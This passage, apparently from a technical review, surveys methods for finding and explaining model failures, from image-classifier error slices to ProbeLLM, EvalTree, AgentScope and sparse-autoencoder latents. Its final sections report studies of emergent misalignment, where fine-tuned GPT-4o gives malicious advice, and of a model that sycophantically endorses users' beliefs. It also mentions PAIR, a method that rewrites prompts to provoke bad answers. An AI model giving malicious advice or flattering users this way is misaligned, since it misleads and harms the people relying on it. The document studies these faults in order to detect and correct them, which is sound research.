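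However, this explanation of the bird errors may be incomplete, because the background could be causing the size error. The encoder sees the whole image. Medium-sized birds are mostly waterbirds, and waterbirds mostly appear on water, so the encoder could have learned to treat water as evidence of medium size. Waterbirds images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so researchers could test this by putting the same landbird on land and checking whether the model still predicts "medium size". They could also replace the wrong size with the right one and count how many predictions become correct. The published experiments don't include either test.

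The researchers describe their explanations as faithful because the concepts lead directly to the prediction. That is a real advantage over a description from CLIP, but it has limits:

- The explanation applies only to the concept model. On waterbirds on land, the ordinary network was 75.0% accurate, the jointly trained concept model 63.6% and the sequentially trained one 47.7%. A developer who trains a concept model to debug an ordinary network may find faults that the network doesn't have, or miss some that it does.
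- The method can't name a concept that is missing from the list. The original bird concepts don't include backgrounds, and the researchers added four because they already knew about the fault. Without them, the method could not have used "lake" as a keyword.
- Wrong concept labels can produce wrong explanations. For the photos of cats and dogs, CLIP supplied the concept labels, so an outside model still influenced the description.
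- Concept values can carry hidden information, a problem called leakage. For example, a model could use a probability of 0.61 for "medium size" to signal a forest and 0.64 to signal a lake. The researchers reduce this by giving the label predictor only rounded values of 0 or 1. But rounding can't guarantee that "medium size" means what its name suggests, especially when joint training rewards the encoder for whatever helps predict the class.

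There is also little evidence about slices that match no known fault, including the misread 3s. The researchers assessed these by looking at examples and keywords, which is how people in the earlier user study came to believe false hypotheses. But the keywords give developers something specific to test. For example, they could collect new pairs with a 3 on the right and measure how often the model reads the 3 as a 2.

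### Repairs that target a diagnosis

If a diagnosis is right, a repair based on it should help the affected group. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training their Waterbirds classifier further on sentences about the two error slices. Accuracy rose from 32.3% to 55.6% on waterbirds on land and from 65.2% to 82.7% on landbirds on water, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell by about one percentage point. A classifier trained from scratch on sentences covering all the groups reached 56.4% on waterbirds on land, although its training did not focus on the failures. Removing the link between birds and backgrounds may therefore have been enough to produce the gain for that group.

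LADDER uses its similarity scores to label each image as having or lacking a proposed attribute. It then builds a balanced set of held-out images and retrains the classifier's last layer on it. This produces one repaired classifier for each hypothesis, and the system chooses between them according to which attribute best matches a new image. Ghosh and colleagues compared this with other repairs, measuring accuracy on the worst group, or performance on collapsed lungs without a chest tube for the X-rays:

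| Repair | Waterbirds | CelebA | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 62.2% | 60.3% |
| Extra weight on earlier mistakes (JTT) | 84.5% | 87.2% | 70.4% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced known groups (DFR) | 88.2% | 87.1% | 70.5% |
| LADDER | 91.4% | 88.9% | 76.2% |

JTT trains a model, gives more weight to the examples that it got wrong, and trains again. It uses no description of what those examples have in common, yet it achieved an improvement of 15.4 points on Waterbirds, compared with LADDER's 22.3, and 25.0 points on CelebA, compared with LADDER's 26.7. Most of the improvement on these datasets therefore didn't require any diagnosis. LADDER's larger lead on X-rays is better evidence that its hypotheses were useful, although its use of several repaired classifiers may also have helped.

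### Different diagnoses with similar repairs

*GH-ESD* provides a more direct comparison. The researchers repaired classifiers using slices from their own method and three others, including FACTS, which first makes a model rely more heavily on spurious cues and then clusters its errors. The table shows the precision of the slices and the worst-group accuracy after repair, averaged over ten runs:

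| Source of slices | Waterbirds: precision-at-10 | Waterbirds: after repair | CelebA: precision-at-10 | CelebA: after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 0.86 | 89.6% | 0.85 | 87.8% |
| Domino | 1.00 | 89.8% | 0.90 | 82.7% |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 88.9% | 0.90 | 60.0% |
| *GH-ESD* | 1.00 | 90.4% | 1.00 | 88.2% |

On Waterbirds, all four repairs worked about equally well, with differences smaller than the variation between runs, even though LADDER's slices were less precise. On CelebA, slices from Domino and FACTS had the same precision, yet accuracy after repair differed by almost 23 points. Whether a repair succeeds therefore doesn't show how accurate the slice or its description was.

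The repair procedure helps explain this. For every method except LADDER, the researchers gave each image one score, based on the slice it matched best. They then retrained the last layer on the images with the highest and lowest scores. The procedure uses the slices only to choose images, so the repair doesn't depend on whether their descriptions identify the cause. A slice described as "birds in daylight" could produce the same repair as one described as "landbirds on water" if it gave high scores to the same images.

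### Fixing one slice and measuring the others

*HiBug2* examines whether error slices are distinct faults. It uses a language model to tag each image with properties such as colour, pose and background, then searches for combinations of tags on which the classifier's accuracy is low. With three tags per slice, it found 1,086 error slices in a small network that classifies five kinds of bear, including teddy bears.

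Many of these slices probably overlap, and some may be due to chance. The method looks for groups of ten or more images on which accuracy is at least 20 points below average. If a model is right 78% of the time, about 5% of random groups of ten will fall that far below average.

In a small experiment, the researchers chose one slice, white teddy bears that were sitting, and trained the network further on 20 new images of them. They then measured three sets of validation images:

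| Validation images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Other error slices sharing one of these tags | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Error slices sharing neither tag | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The slices that shared a tag improved slightly, which suggests some of them had a common cause. Those that shared neither tag got worse, probably because the network had adapted too closely to the 20 images. The repair affected the intended group most, but this doesn't show that whiteness or sitting caused the errors, because any 20 teddy bears might have made the network more willing to predict "teddy bear". Testing the repaired network on polar bears, which it had confused with white teddy bears, would help rule that out.

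A separate experiment in *HiBug2* used random images as a control. Adding 500 images chosen to match error slices raised the bear classifier's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%. Choosing the images therefore accounted for only 2.2 of the 5.9 percentage points gained. For an object detector, random images raised average precision only from 0.651 to 0.655, while chosen images raised it to 0.683. Both results measure performance on the whole test set, so they support the method of choosing images more than any particular hypothesis.

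### What a control has to hold constant

The *GH-ESD* researchers also repaired an object detector that often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. They scored how well each object in COCO's training photos fitted this description, then trained the detector with more weight on groups where its errors were high. For comparison, they trained another copy in the usual way on the same 3,252 photos of bicycles:

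| Repair | Average precision for bicycles | Average recall for bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.20 | 39.33 |
| Ordinary further training | 28.58 | 41.14 |
| Training weighted using the hypothesis | 33.59 | 47.09 |

The two training runs sensibly used the same photos, but the weighted run also had a different objective and a learning rate five times as high, and either could have produced some of the improvement. The scores also cover all bicycles, so they don't show whether the model improved most on the partly hidden ones.

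A better control would keep the weighted objective, the learning rate and the photos the same, but shuffle the hypothesis scores among the photos. The two training runs would then differ only in which photos counted as matching the description. If the real scores still gave a larger improvement on new photos of partly hidden bicycles, the researchers could attribute the difference to the description.

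Even that would leave the cause uncertain, because the photos might share another property. For example, people who hide part of a bicycle are often riding it, so the detector could be struggling with moving bicycles. The researchers could compare two repairs, one that trains the detector on ridden bicycles in full view and one that trains it on parked bicycles partly hidden behind a person, with the same number of photos and the same training settings. If being hidden is the problem, the parked bicycles should help more.

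The same approach could separate the two explanations for the misclassified landbirds. One repair would add images of small landbirds on water, and the other would add images of medium-sized landbirds on land. Testing both repaired models on the same new birds, each pasted once onto land and once onto water, would show how much of the remaining error depends on the background and how much on size.

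## Describing where language models fail

The image classifiers in the last section chose between fixed classes, so a program could check each answer against a label. A language model writes free text, and two correct answers may share few words, so a person or another language model usually has to judge them. Because users can ask about anything, developers also have no ready-made list of groups to compare. But a language model can write a new test question for a few cents, while most of the earlier methods depended on existing photos.

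### Text classifiers with fixed answers

Slice discovery for text began with models that choose from a fixed set of answers. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called DEIM and a method called Edisa for models that classify text, for example as grammatical or ungrammatical. Edisa groups examples much as Domino does with images, but it represents each mistake by how far the model's predicted probabilities were from the right answer.

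In tests on nine datasets, Edisa learned groups from labelled examples, then flagged new examples that the classifier was likely to get wrong. With BERT, a widely used text model, an average of 63% of the flagged examples were real errors. The figure was 51% both for Domino and for picking the examples on which BERT was least confident.

To describe a group, DEIM checks whether any of 38 linguistic features, such as negation or a long sentence, is more common inside the group than outside it. In one group of errors, a classifier had accepted sentences with misused prepositions, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on." DEIM can't describe a weakness that its list of features doesn't cover, which would be a serious limitation when debugging a chatbot.

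### How ProbeLLM searches for failures

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding failure modes, which are recurring patterns of mistakes with a shared cause. The method generates its own questions and descriptions.

The search starts from questions in five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), Python programming (MBPP), common sense (HellaSwag) and popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). A language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, then writes new questions in one of two ways. In Macro mode, it receives typical questions from the topics covered so far and writes one on a different topic. In Micro mode, it writes a close variant of one question, for instance by changing a name.

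ProbeLLM stores the questions in a tree, with each new question attached to the one it came from. To decide which question to build on next, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that balances promising branches against little-explored ones. For a question *v* that ProbeLLM has already built on, the score is

$$\mathrm{UCB}(v\mid u)=\frac{E(v)}{N(v)}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here *N(v)* is the number of new questions that came from *v*, *E(v)* is how many of those the model got wrong, and *N(u)* is the number that came from *v*'s parent, *u*. The constant β sets how much the search favours questions it has rarely tried.

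In an invented example, β is 0.5 and the parent has led to 20 questions. One of its children has led to 10 questions, six of which the model got wrong, so its score is 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87. Another child has led to only two questions, one of which the model got wrong, so its score is 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11. ProbeLLM builds on the second child, because two attempts are too few to rule it out. ProbeLLM uses the same rule to choose between Macro and Micro.

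ProbeLLM uses only questions with definite answers. GPT-5.2 writes each question and works out its reference answer, and it can run Python code and search the web while doing so. GPT-5.2 also acts as the judge, which only has to decide whether each answer from the tested model agrees with the reference.

### From wrong answers to failure modes

For each wrong answer, GPT-5.2 writes a short account of how it differs from the reference, and ProbeLLM embeds this account together with the question before clustering the failures. Clustering by the question's content alone would mostly sort failures by topic, and the model may make several kinds of mistake on one topic. With the account included, two chemistry questions can fall in different clusters if the model misread a formula in one and made an arithmetic error in the other. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups failures that lie in dense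 regions and leaves out isolated ones as noise.

A description based only on failures can be too broad, as with the snowy stop signs. ProbeLLM tries to prevent this by showing the language model that writes the description where the failures stop. It gives that model a few failures from the centre of the cluster and a few from its edge, and pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. ProbeLLM skips this comparison for clusters below a minimum size. The correctly answered questions can narrow a description, but they don't provide an error rate.

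### Twelve models and two baselines

Huang and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS 20B, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral, Ministral 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, OLMo 3 7B and Granite 4.0. They ran 100 search steps for each model on each benchmark. Error rates on the generated questions ranged from 31% to 90%.

For four of the models, the team also clustered the failures on the existing benchmark questions:

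| Model | Failure modes: ProbeLLM | Failure modes: existing benchmarks | Average size: ProbeLLM | Average size: existing benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 4 | 12.6 | 60.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 18 | 6 | 10.6 | 25.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 2 | 13.6 | 114.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 4 | 10.8 | 30.3 |

For Llama, ProbeLLM's failures formed 19 groups and the other source's formed 4, although each source supplied about 240 clustered failures, so ProbeLLM's extra modes don't simply reflect a larger number of failures. But Micro mode may explain part of the difference, because it generates several variants of one question. The variants' embeddings are likely to be close together, and HDBSCAN clusters points in dense regions. A failure mode with 11 members could therefore be 11 versions of one hard question.

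In a separate comparison of model generations, the number of modes fell from 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 5 for GPT-5.2, as the error rate fell from 75% to 29%. Among small Mistral models, the oldest and newest both had 16 modes, although the error rate fell from 81% to 57%.

The team compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods, using Llama 3.1 8B as the tested model. AutoDetect writes harder questions on topics where the model did badly, and PAIR repeatedly rewrites a prompt to provoke a bad answer. These are the error rates on the questions each method produced:

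| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| MBPP | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| MMLU | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA | 56% | 40% | 78% |

HDBSCAN also left fewer of ProbeLLM's failures unclustered (37%, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR). Huang and colleagues point out that PAIR was designed to find successful attacks, so it is more a reference point than a competitor. The error rates show that ProbeLLM finds failures efficiently, but they are not estimates of how often Llama fails in general, because the search favours questions that lead to failures.

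Five people checked the failure modes. When shown four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked the odd one out 93% of the time. They also rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. These checks mostly measure coherence, and in the study of misclassified photos, coherence didn't predict whether a hypothesis was correct.

### A library database that stored authors twice

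One published failure mode concerns database design. The task was to design a database for a public library that would prevent update anomalies, inconsistencies that arise when a fact is stored in two places and someone changes only one. The reference answer had a table of books, a table of authors and a table linking the two. The tested model produced the same three tables but also put an author column in the table of books, so a librarian correcting an author's name would have to change it in two places.

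Some of the answer's rules for rejecting invalid data also wrongly looked up information in other tables, which most database systems don't allow such rules to do.

ProbeLLM grouped this and similar failures under the name "Constraint Drift in Relational Schema Design". According to the description, the model writes plausible designs that reintroduce redundancy and include unenforceable rules. The suggested cause is "pattern-matching against common schema templates" without checking what the rules mean.

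The first part is easy to test. A developer could write 200 new design tasks without using the search, each asking for a database of, for example, films and actors or recipes and ingredients. A program could check each design for duplicated columns and try to run its rules in a real database. If the model made these mistakes in only a few of the 200 designs, or no more often than in other database tasks of similar difficulty, the claim of a systematic weakness would be false.

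The suggested cause needs a separate test. If the model is copying common templates, it should make the mistake more often in familiar settings, such as libraries, than in invented ones with the same structure. Equal rates would count against this explanation. Some methods look for causes in a model's internal activity, but ProbeLLM can't because it uses only questions and answers.

The example also only loosely fits the rule that questions must have definite answers, because a library database can have several good designs. The judge therefore has to decide whether a difference from the reference is a mistake. The duplicated column clearly is one, but other differences might not be.

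### A tree of capabilities

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, look for weaknesses in the results of an existing benchmark, without writing new test questions. Their method builds a tree in four steps:

1. A language model describes the capability that each question tests, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. A separate model embeds these descriptions.
3. K-means splits the questions into groups, then splits each group again, until every branch ends in a single question. The method chooses the number of groups at each split by how well separated they are.
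4. Working upwards from the questions, a language model summarises the capabilities below each branching point.

EvalTree then calculates the tested model's accuracy at every node in the tree. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those about using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

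To decide whether a branch is weak, EvalTree uses a binomial test. If the model's true accuracy were τ, the probability of getting at most *k* of *n* questions right would be

$$P(X\le k)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\tau^{i}(1-\tau)^{n-i}$$

The user chooses τ. Suppose it is 60% and the model gets 45% of a branch's questions right. If the model's true accuracy on the branch were 60%, the probability of a result at least this bad would be about 0.13 with 20 questions, so the result could easily be chance. With 40 questions, the probability would be about 0.04.

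EvalTree reports a branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are also weak. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic arithmetic within it, the method moves down the tree to a weak part, such as abstract algebra. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for running many tests, so some reported branches may look weak only by chance.

EvalTree avoids the selection effect that can make groups of only failures misleading, because it groups questions without using the model's results. Each branch therefore contains successes as well as failures. But EvalTree can find only the weaknesses that the benchmark's questions reveal, while ProbeLLM can explore topics that the benchmark left out.

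The team compared EvalTree with two other methods on MATH and on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. TextDiff shows a language model samples of failures and successes and asks what might explain the difference. QualEval sorts the questions into a single list of capabilities. One test measured how badly the model did on new questions that matched each reported weakness. In another, a program generated results for an imaginary model with planted weaknesses, and the team measured the overlap between the questions covered by the reported weaknesses and those covered by the planted ones. EvalTree identified weaknesses more precisely and more completely than both methods, even though TextDiff had the unfair advantage of being able to use the same procedure that the evaluation used to match questions with capabilities.

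### Training on the reported weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues also had a language model write training examples aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had reported on MATH. Training on these raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on examples written for a generic capability, such as "mathematical reasoning". The comparison is informative because both sets of examples were synthetic and differed mainly in the guidance used to write them.

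Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of failures found by ProbeLLM and questions that the models had answered correctly. Scores improved on questions with high error rates, with the best results from about 150 to 200 training examples, and stayed stable on ordinary benchmark questions. This is weaker evidence for the failure modes, because the original models had got most of the test questions wrong, so even a random change to a model could have raised its score.

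*A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile et al., 2026) traces a failure of IBM's Granite 3.3 8B to its training data. The model did badly at filling in missing code. The code it wrote was largely correct but often had the wrong indentation. Code in the training data had always been cut at logical boundaries, so the missing pieces rarely contained any indentation.

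The team cut the code at random points instead and trained the base version of the model on the result. First-try accuracy rose from 0.15 to 0.72 on single-line gaps and from 0.06 to 0.45 on multi-line gaps. A program, not a judge model, checked the answers by running the code. The team did not train a second model on the same amount of code cut in the old way, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new cuts.

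### Locating the decisive error in an agent's run

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The record of a failed run can be over a hundred steps long, and a mistake near the start may have no visible effect until the end. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, which condenses the record before looking for the cause of the failure.

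AgentScope turns the run into a graph. Each step becomes a point with a short summary of its purpose, the agent's reasoning and actions, and signals such as missing information. Lines between the points show which steps depend on which. AgentScope then checks the graph for ten types of failure, including repeating the same steps, stopping too early and overlooking information the agent already had. Each check is a rule with a condition that a language model evaluates. For example, the rule for an action that doesn't match its purpose is, in simplified form,

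$$\exists\,t:\;\neg\,\mathrm{aligned}(\mathrm{purpose}_{t-1},\,\mathrm{action}_t)$$

This means that at some step *t*, the agent's action didn't fit the purpose it had stated in the previous step. The checks may flag several steps, so a final stage picks the one that best explains why the run failed.

Bi and colleagues compared AgentScope with a language model that read the whole record at once and with one that read it step by step. They used two collections of failed runs. AgentErrata has 303 runs, which the team made by injecting faults into successful runs. Who&When, an existing dataset, has 184 runs in which people had marked the mistake, 126 from automatically generated agent systems and 58 from hand-built ones. The table shows how often each method found the exact step without seeing the solution to the task:

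| Language model | Method | AgentErrata | Who&When, generated | Who&When, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole record | 2.1% | 16.7% | 5.2% |
| | Step by step | 8.9% | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| | AgentScope | 30.0% | 28.6% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Whole record | 3.3% | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| | Step by step | 1.3% | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| | AgentScope | 31.4% | 25.4% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Whole record | 0.7% | 27.0% | 3.6% |
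| | Step by step | 17.8% | 34.1% | 15.5% |
| | AgentScope | 35.0% | 36.5% | 25.9% |

AgentScope's lead is largest on AgentErrata, where it also named the right type of failure in 44% to 46% of runs. But the team injected the same ten types of failure that AgentScope checks for, so this benchmark suits it unusually well. On Who&When, its advantage disappeared with GPT-5.1. When answers within three steps of the marked one also counted as correct, reading the whole record at once did better than AgentScope on the generated systems (78.6% against 65.9%).

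Bi and colleagues attribute this partly to how people labelled Who&When. The labels generally mark the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the decisive one. In one run, the label marks step 4, where a web-browsing agent retrieved a page of search results without extracting the details it needed. The agent could still have recovered, but it later kept clicking on the same page without making progress, and the run stopped when a content filter caused an error.

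The explanation is plausible. A researcher could test it by correcting step 4, letting the agent continue from there, and measuring how often it succeeds, then doing the same for a later step. AgentErrata has an advantage for this test because each run succeeded before the team added the fault.

AgentScope explains one run at a time, so its output isn't yet evidence of a systematic error. A developer would have to collect diagnoses from many runs to find out whether, for example, the agent gets stuck in loops more often on shopping websites than elsewhere. The developer would also need to check successful runs, which may contain loops too.

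### Mistakes by the judge

A judge's mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge that catches all 50 failures but also rejects 5% of the correct answers will record about 48 false failures, almost as many as the real ones.

Shbita and colleagues found a case like this when testing models that answered questions using retrieved documents. Several models failed on the same questions, which suggested a problem with the benchmark. Comparing the judge with human experts showed it was unreliable, and some of the reference answers were wrong. After they revised the reference answers and the judging, the four models' correctness scores rose by 0.14 to 0.16. Granite 3.2 8B went from 0.74 to 0.90, so more than half of its apparent errors disappeared without any change to the model.

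Correct answers wrongly recorded as failures can also form a convincing cluster if their reference answers have similar faults. ProbeLLM's search could make this worse because it builds on questions that led to recorded failures, even when the reference answer was wrong and the model was right.

Huang and colleagues' evidence against this objection comes from the same five people who checked the failure modes. They judged 93.6% of the reference answers to be correct and agreed completely with GPT-5.2 on whether the models' answers were right. But they saw the reference answers while checking GPT-5.2's judgements, so a wrong reference answer could have misled both them and GPT-5.2. All five were computer science students, and some of the questions were highly specialised. One of GPT-5.2's own failure modes, for example, concerned a detail of electron spectroscopy.

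Even a small share of wrong reference answers can matter. If 6.4% of the reference answers were wrong, and a model with a 36% error rate was right in each of those cases, those cases would account for about 18% of its failures.

The error rates also call for caution because they depend on which model wrote the questions. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote them instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average error rate rose for all four models tested, with Gemini 2.5 Flash's rising from 31% to 56%. Llama may have written harder questions, but it is also the weaker of the two writers and may have made more mistakes in the reference answers. Experts could help distinguish these explanations by checking a sample of each writer's reference answers.

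EvalTree is less exposed to this problem on MATH, where the answers are definite and known. It still uses a language model to identify what each question tests, and the evaluation uses one to find matching questions. AgentScope relies on language models at every stage. Bi and colleagues tuned its checks on synthetic cases and verified them by hand, but AgentScope still picked the wrong step in about two-thirds of the AgentErrata runs.

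### Generated questions and real use

A real failure mode may hardly matter if users never ask the questions that trigger it. This objection applies most to ProbeLLM, because its search moves towards whatever the model gets wrong. Developers can start the search from their own users' prompts instead of benchmark questions, but Macro mode is designed to move away from topics it has already covered. Huang and colleagues show that the failures are varied and mostly absent from existing benchmarks, but they don't show how common the failures are in practice.

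EvalTree has better evidence on this point because WildChat contains real conversations, although MATH does not. AgentScope's evidence is also mixed, and its lead was smaller on Who&When, where the faults arose without deliberate injection, than on AgentErrata, where they are artificial.

A developer could check how much a failure mode matters by having a language model label which conversations in a random sample of real ones fit the description, as SemSlicer does for comments. People could then grade the answers in those conversations and in a random group of the others. For the database example, the labels would show how often users ask for database designs, and the grades would show whether the model makes more mistakes on those requests than on others.

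## Tracing language model faults to internal features

ProbeLLM suggested that the model produces bad database designs because it copies common templates. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for causes there. Many use a sparse autoencoder to split that activity into latents, look for latents linked to a fault, then change them to see whether the fault changes too.

### Splitting activity into latents

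A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, the list has 3,584 numbers. A single number usually helps represent many unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret by itself.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to take activations apart and put them back together. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe its usual form:

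$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc})\qquad \hat x=W_{dec}\,f+b_{dec}$$

Here *x* is the activation, *f* is the list of latent values and *x̂* is the reconstruction. The autoencoder learns the matrices *W* and offsets *b*, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list *f* is longer than *x*. The autoencoder Kim and colleagues studied has 16,384 latents for the 3,584 numbers in Gemma's activation. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but also pushes most latent values to zero, so typically fewer than 1% of the latents are active for any one token. Each latent has a direction that it adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

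Without the sparsity requirement, the autoencoder could copy the original numbers, which would explain nothing. In a made-up example, an activation has two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation from 1.2 of the first latent and 1.6 of the second, or from 2 of the third alone. The sparsity requirement favours the second option because it uses fewer latents. If many texts about cooking produce activations in that direction, one latent can cover all of them, so latents tend to line up with patterns that recur across texts, though training doesn't guarantee that a person would recognise those patterns.

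Templeton et al. (2026, first released in 2024) showed that the method works on a commercial model by training autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. The latents responded to the same concept in different languages and in images, although the autoencoders had trained only on text.

### Naming a latent

The autoencoder's latents come without names, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to. They run the language model on a large body of text and collect the passages where the latent is most active. A latent that is most active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" probably responds to mathematics, while one that is most active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" probably responds to misspellings. There are too many latents for people to read all the examples, so a language model usually writes the names.

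Researchers also look at which tokens a latent makes the model more likely to produce. Each token has a direction in the model's output layer, and a technique called the logit lens lists the tokens whose directions are closest to the latent's.

Even when latents have names, a developer would have too many activations to read. According to a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations. Many of these concern syntax or the choice of a particular word. The developer therefore needs a way to pick out the few latents that matter for a fault.

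### Comparing a model before and after training

One way to trace a fault to internal features is to compare the faulty model with an earlier version that didn't have the fault. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) does this for emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to its training. Betley and colleagues had found this effect after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, a model trained on such advice might suggest selling counterfeit goods when asked how to make a quick buck.

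Their comparison had four steps:

1. Run both versions of the model on 44 test prompts and record the average value of each of 2.1 million latents.
2. Rank the latents by how much they rose after the fine-tuning, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the model with each of these latents, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation of every token, and have another language model grade the answers.
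4. Read the strongest examples of the latents that had the largest effects.

The latent with the largest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the team named it "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o with it raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 57%. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other strong latents were related to sarcasm.

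The toxic persona latent also gave an early sign of bad training data. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, while the model's misalignment score was still about zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The team knew which latent to monitor because it had already studied misaligned models. The researchers also ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, but a developer would have had to recognise them as warning signs.

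Two members of the team, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), later pointed out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the latents that change most do not necessarily cause the fault. For example, fine-tuning on bad health advice might strongly activate a latent for medical vocabulary that has nothing to do with malice. Steering would show whether a latent causes the fault, but it is too slow to try on every latent, so a causal latent that misses the shortlist is never tested.

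The method also requires two closely related models, one with the fault and one without. Many developers have only the faulty model, as did the arthritis model's engineer, who didn't know about the hospital tag.

### Estimating what would happen without a latent

Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead estimate how much each latent contributed to a particular answer, which takes only one model. They start with the loss, *L*, which is low when the model considers the answer likely. If a latent helped to produce the answer, removing it should make the answer less likely and raise the loss. "Removing" here means resetting the activity along the latent's direction to its average over a wide range of prompts:

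$$\Delta L_i=L(a\cdot d_i\leftarrow\bar a\cdot d_i)-L(a\cdot d_i)$$

In this formula, *a* is the activation at one token of the prompt, *ā* is the average activation and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of latent *i*. The dot product *a*·*d<sub>i</sub>* measures how far the activation extends in that direction, and the arrow means that the average replaces it.

Calculating this exactly would mean running the model again for each latent, and the autoencoder has about two million. The researchers therefore use a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line near its current value. The change in loss is then approximately the slope multiplied by the distance moved. The slope along the latent is *g*·*d<sub>i</sub>*, where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Resetting the latent moves the activity from *a*·*d<sub>i</sub>* to *ā*·*d<sub>i</sub>*,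 so

$$\Delta L_i\approx(g\cdot d_i)(\bar a\cdot d_i-a\cdot d_i)=-(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

The attribution score is therefore minus the gradient along the latent, times the amount by which the latent's activity exceeds its average. If the gradient is −0.5 and the excess is 2, the score is −(−0.5) × 2 = +1, so removing the latent should raise the loss by about 1. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the answer's probability, the answer would become about 2.7 times less likely.

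A latent scores zero if either factor is zero. A latent with an excess of 2 and a gradient of zero is unusually active but makes no difference to the answer. A latent with a gradient of −0.5 and no excess would make the answer more likely if it were more active, but it wasn't unusually active on this prompt, so it doesn't explain why the model gave the answer.

The straight line can be a poor approximation. If the slope is −0.5 for the first unit of the reset and zero for the second, the loss rises by 0.5, not the 1 that the straight line predicts. The score could also miss a latent that becomes active only while the model writes its answer, because the score is calculated on the prompt's tokens.

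Many latents make any answer more likely, for instance by helping the model write grammatical English. To filter these out, Dupre la Tour and Mossing use pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the fault and one without, and subtract the good answer's score from the bad answer's. The excess is the same for both answers because the prompt is the same, so only the gradients differ. If the gradient is −0.5 for the bad answer and −0.4 for the good one, the scores are 1.0 and 0.8, and the difference is only 0.2. They average the scores over the tokens of each prompt and the differences over many pairs. Because every prompt shares the same latents, this average can summarise what a whole set of bad answers has in common, whereas a heatmap explains only one input.

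### One latent behind two faults

The first test used a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. The researchers collected 35 pairs of its answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. They then selected the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution. The logit lens associated many of these latents with words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

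To check the selection, the researchers subtracted each latent from the misaligned model and added it to a separate model that showed no misalignment, then had GPT-5 grade the new answers. They repeated the test with the 100 latents that the older comparison ranked highest. The attribution list contained more latents that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and its average effect was larger. This is expected, since attribution selects for an estimated effect on the answer, but it suggests that the straight-line approximation is good enough to produce a useful shortlist.

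The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers collected 148 pairs of appropriate and inappropriate answers and repeated the procedure. Again, attribution found more latents that changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

The same latent had the largest attribution difference in both tests. It also caused each fault more strongly than any other tested latent, increasing misalignment by 53% and undue agreement by 40%. It is unclear from the post whether these are percentage points, but the misalignment figure probably is, because a relative increase would mean little in a model that showed no misalignment to begin with.

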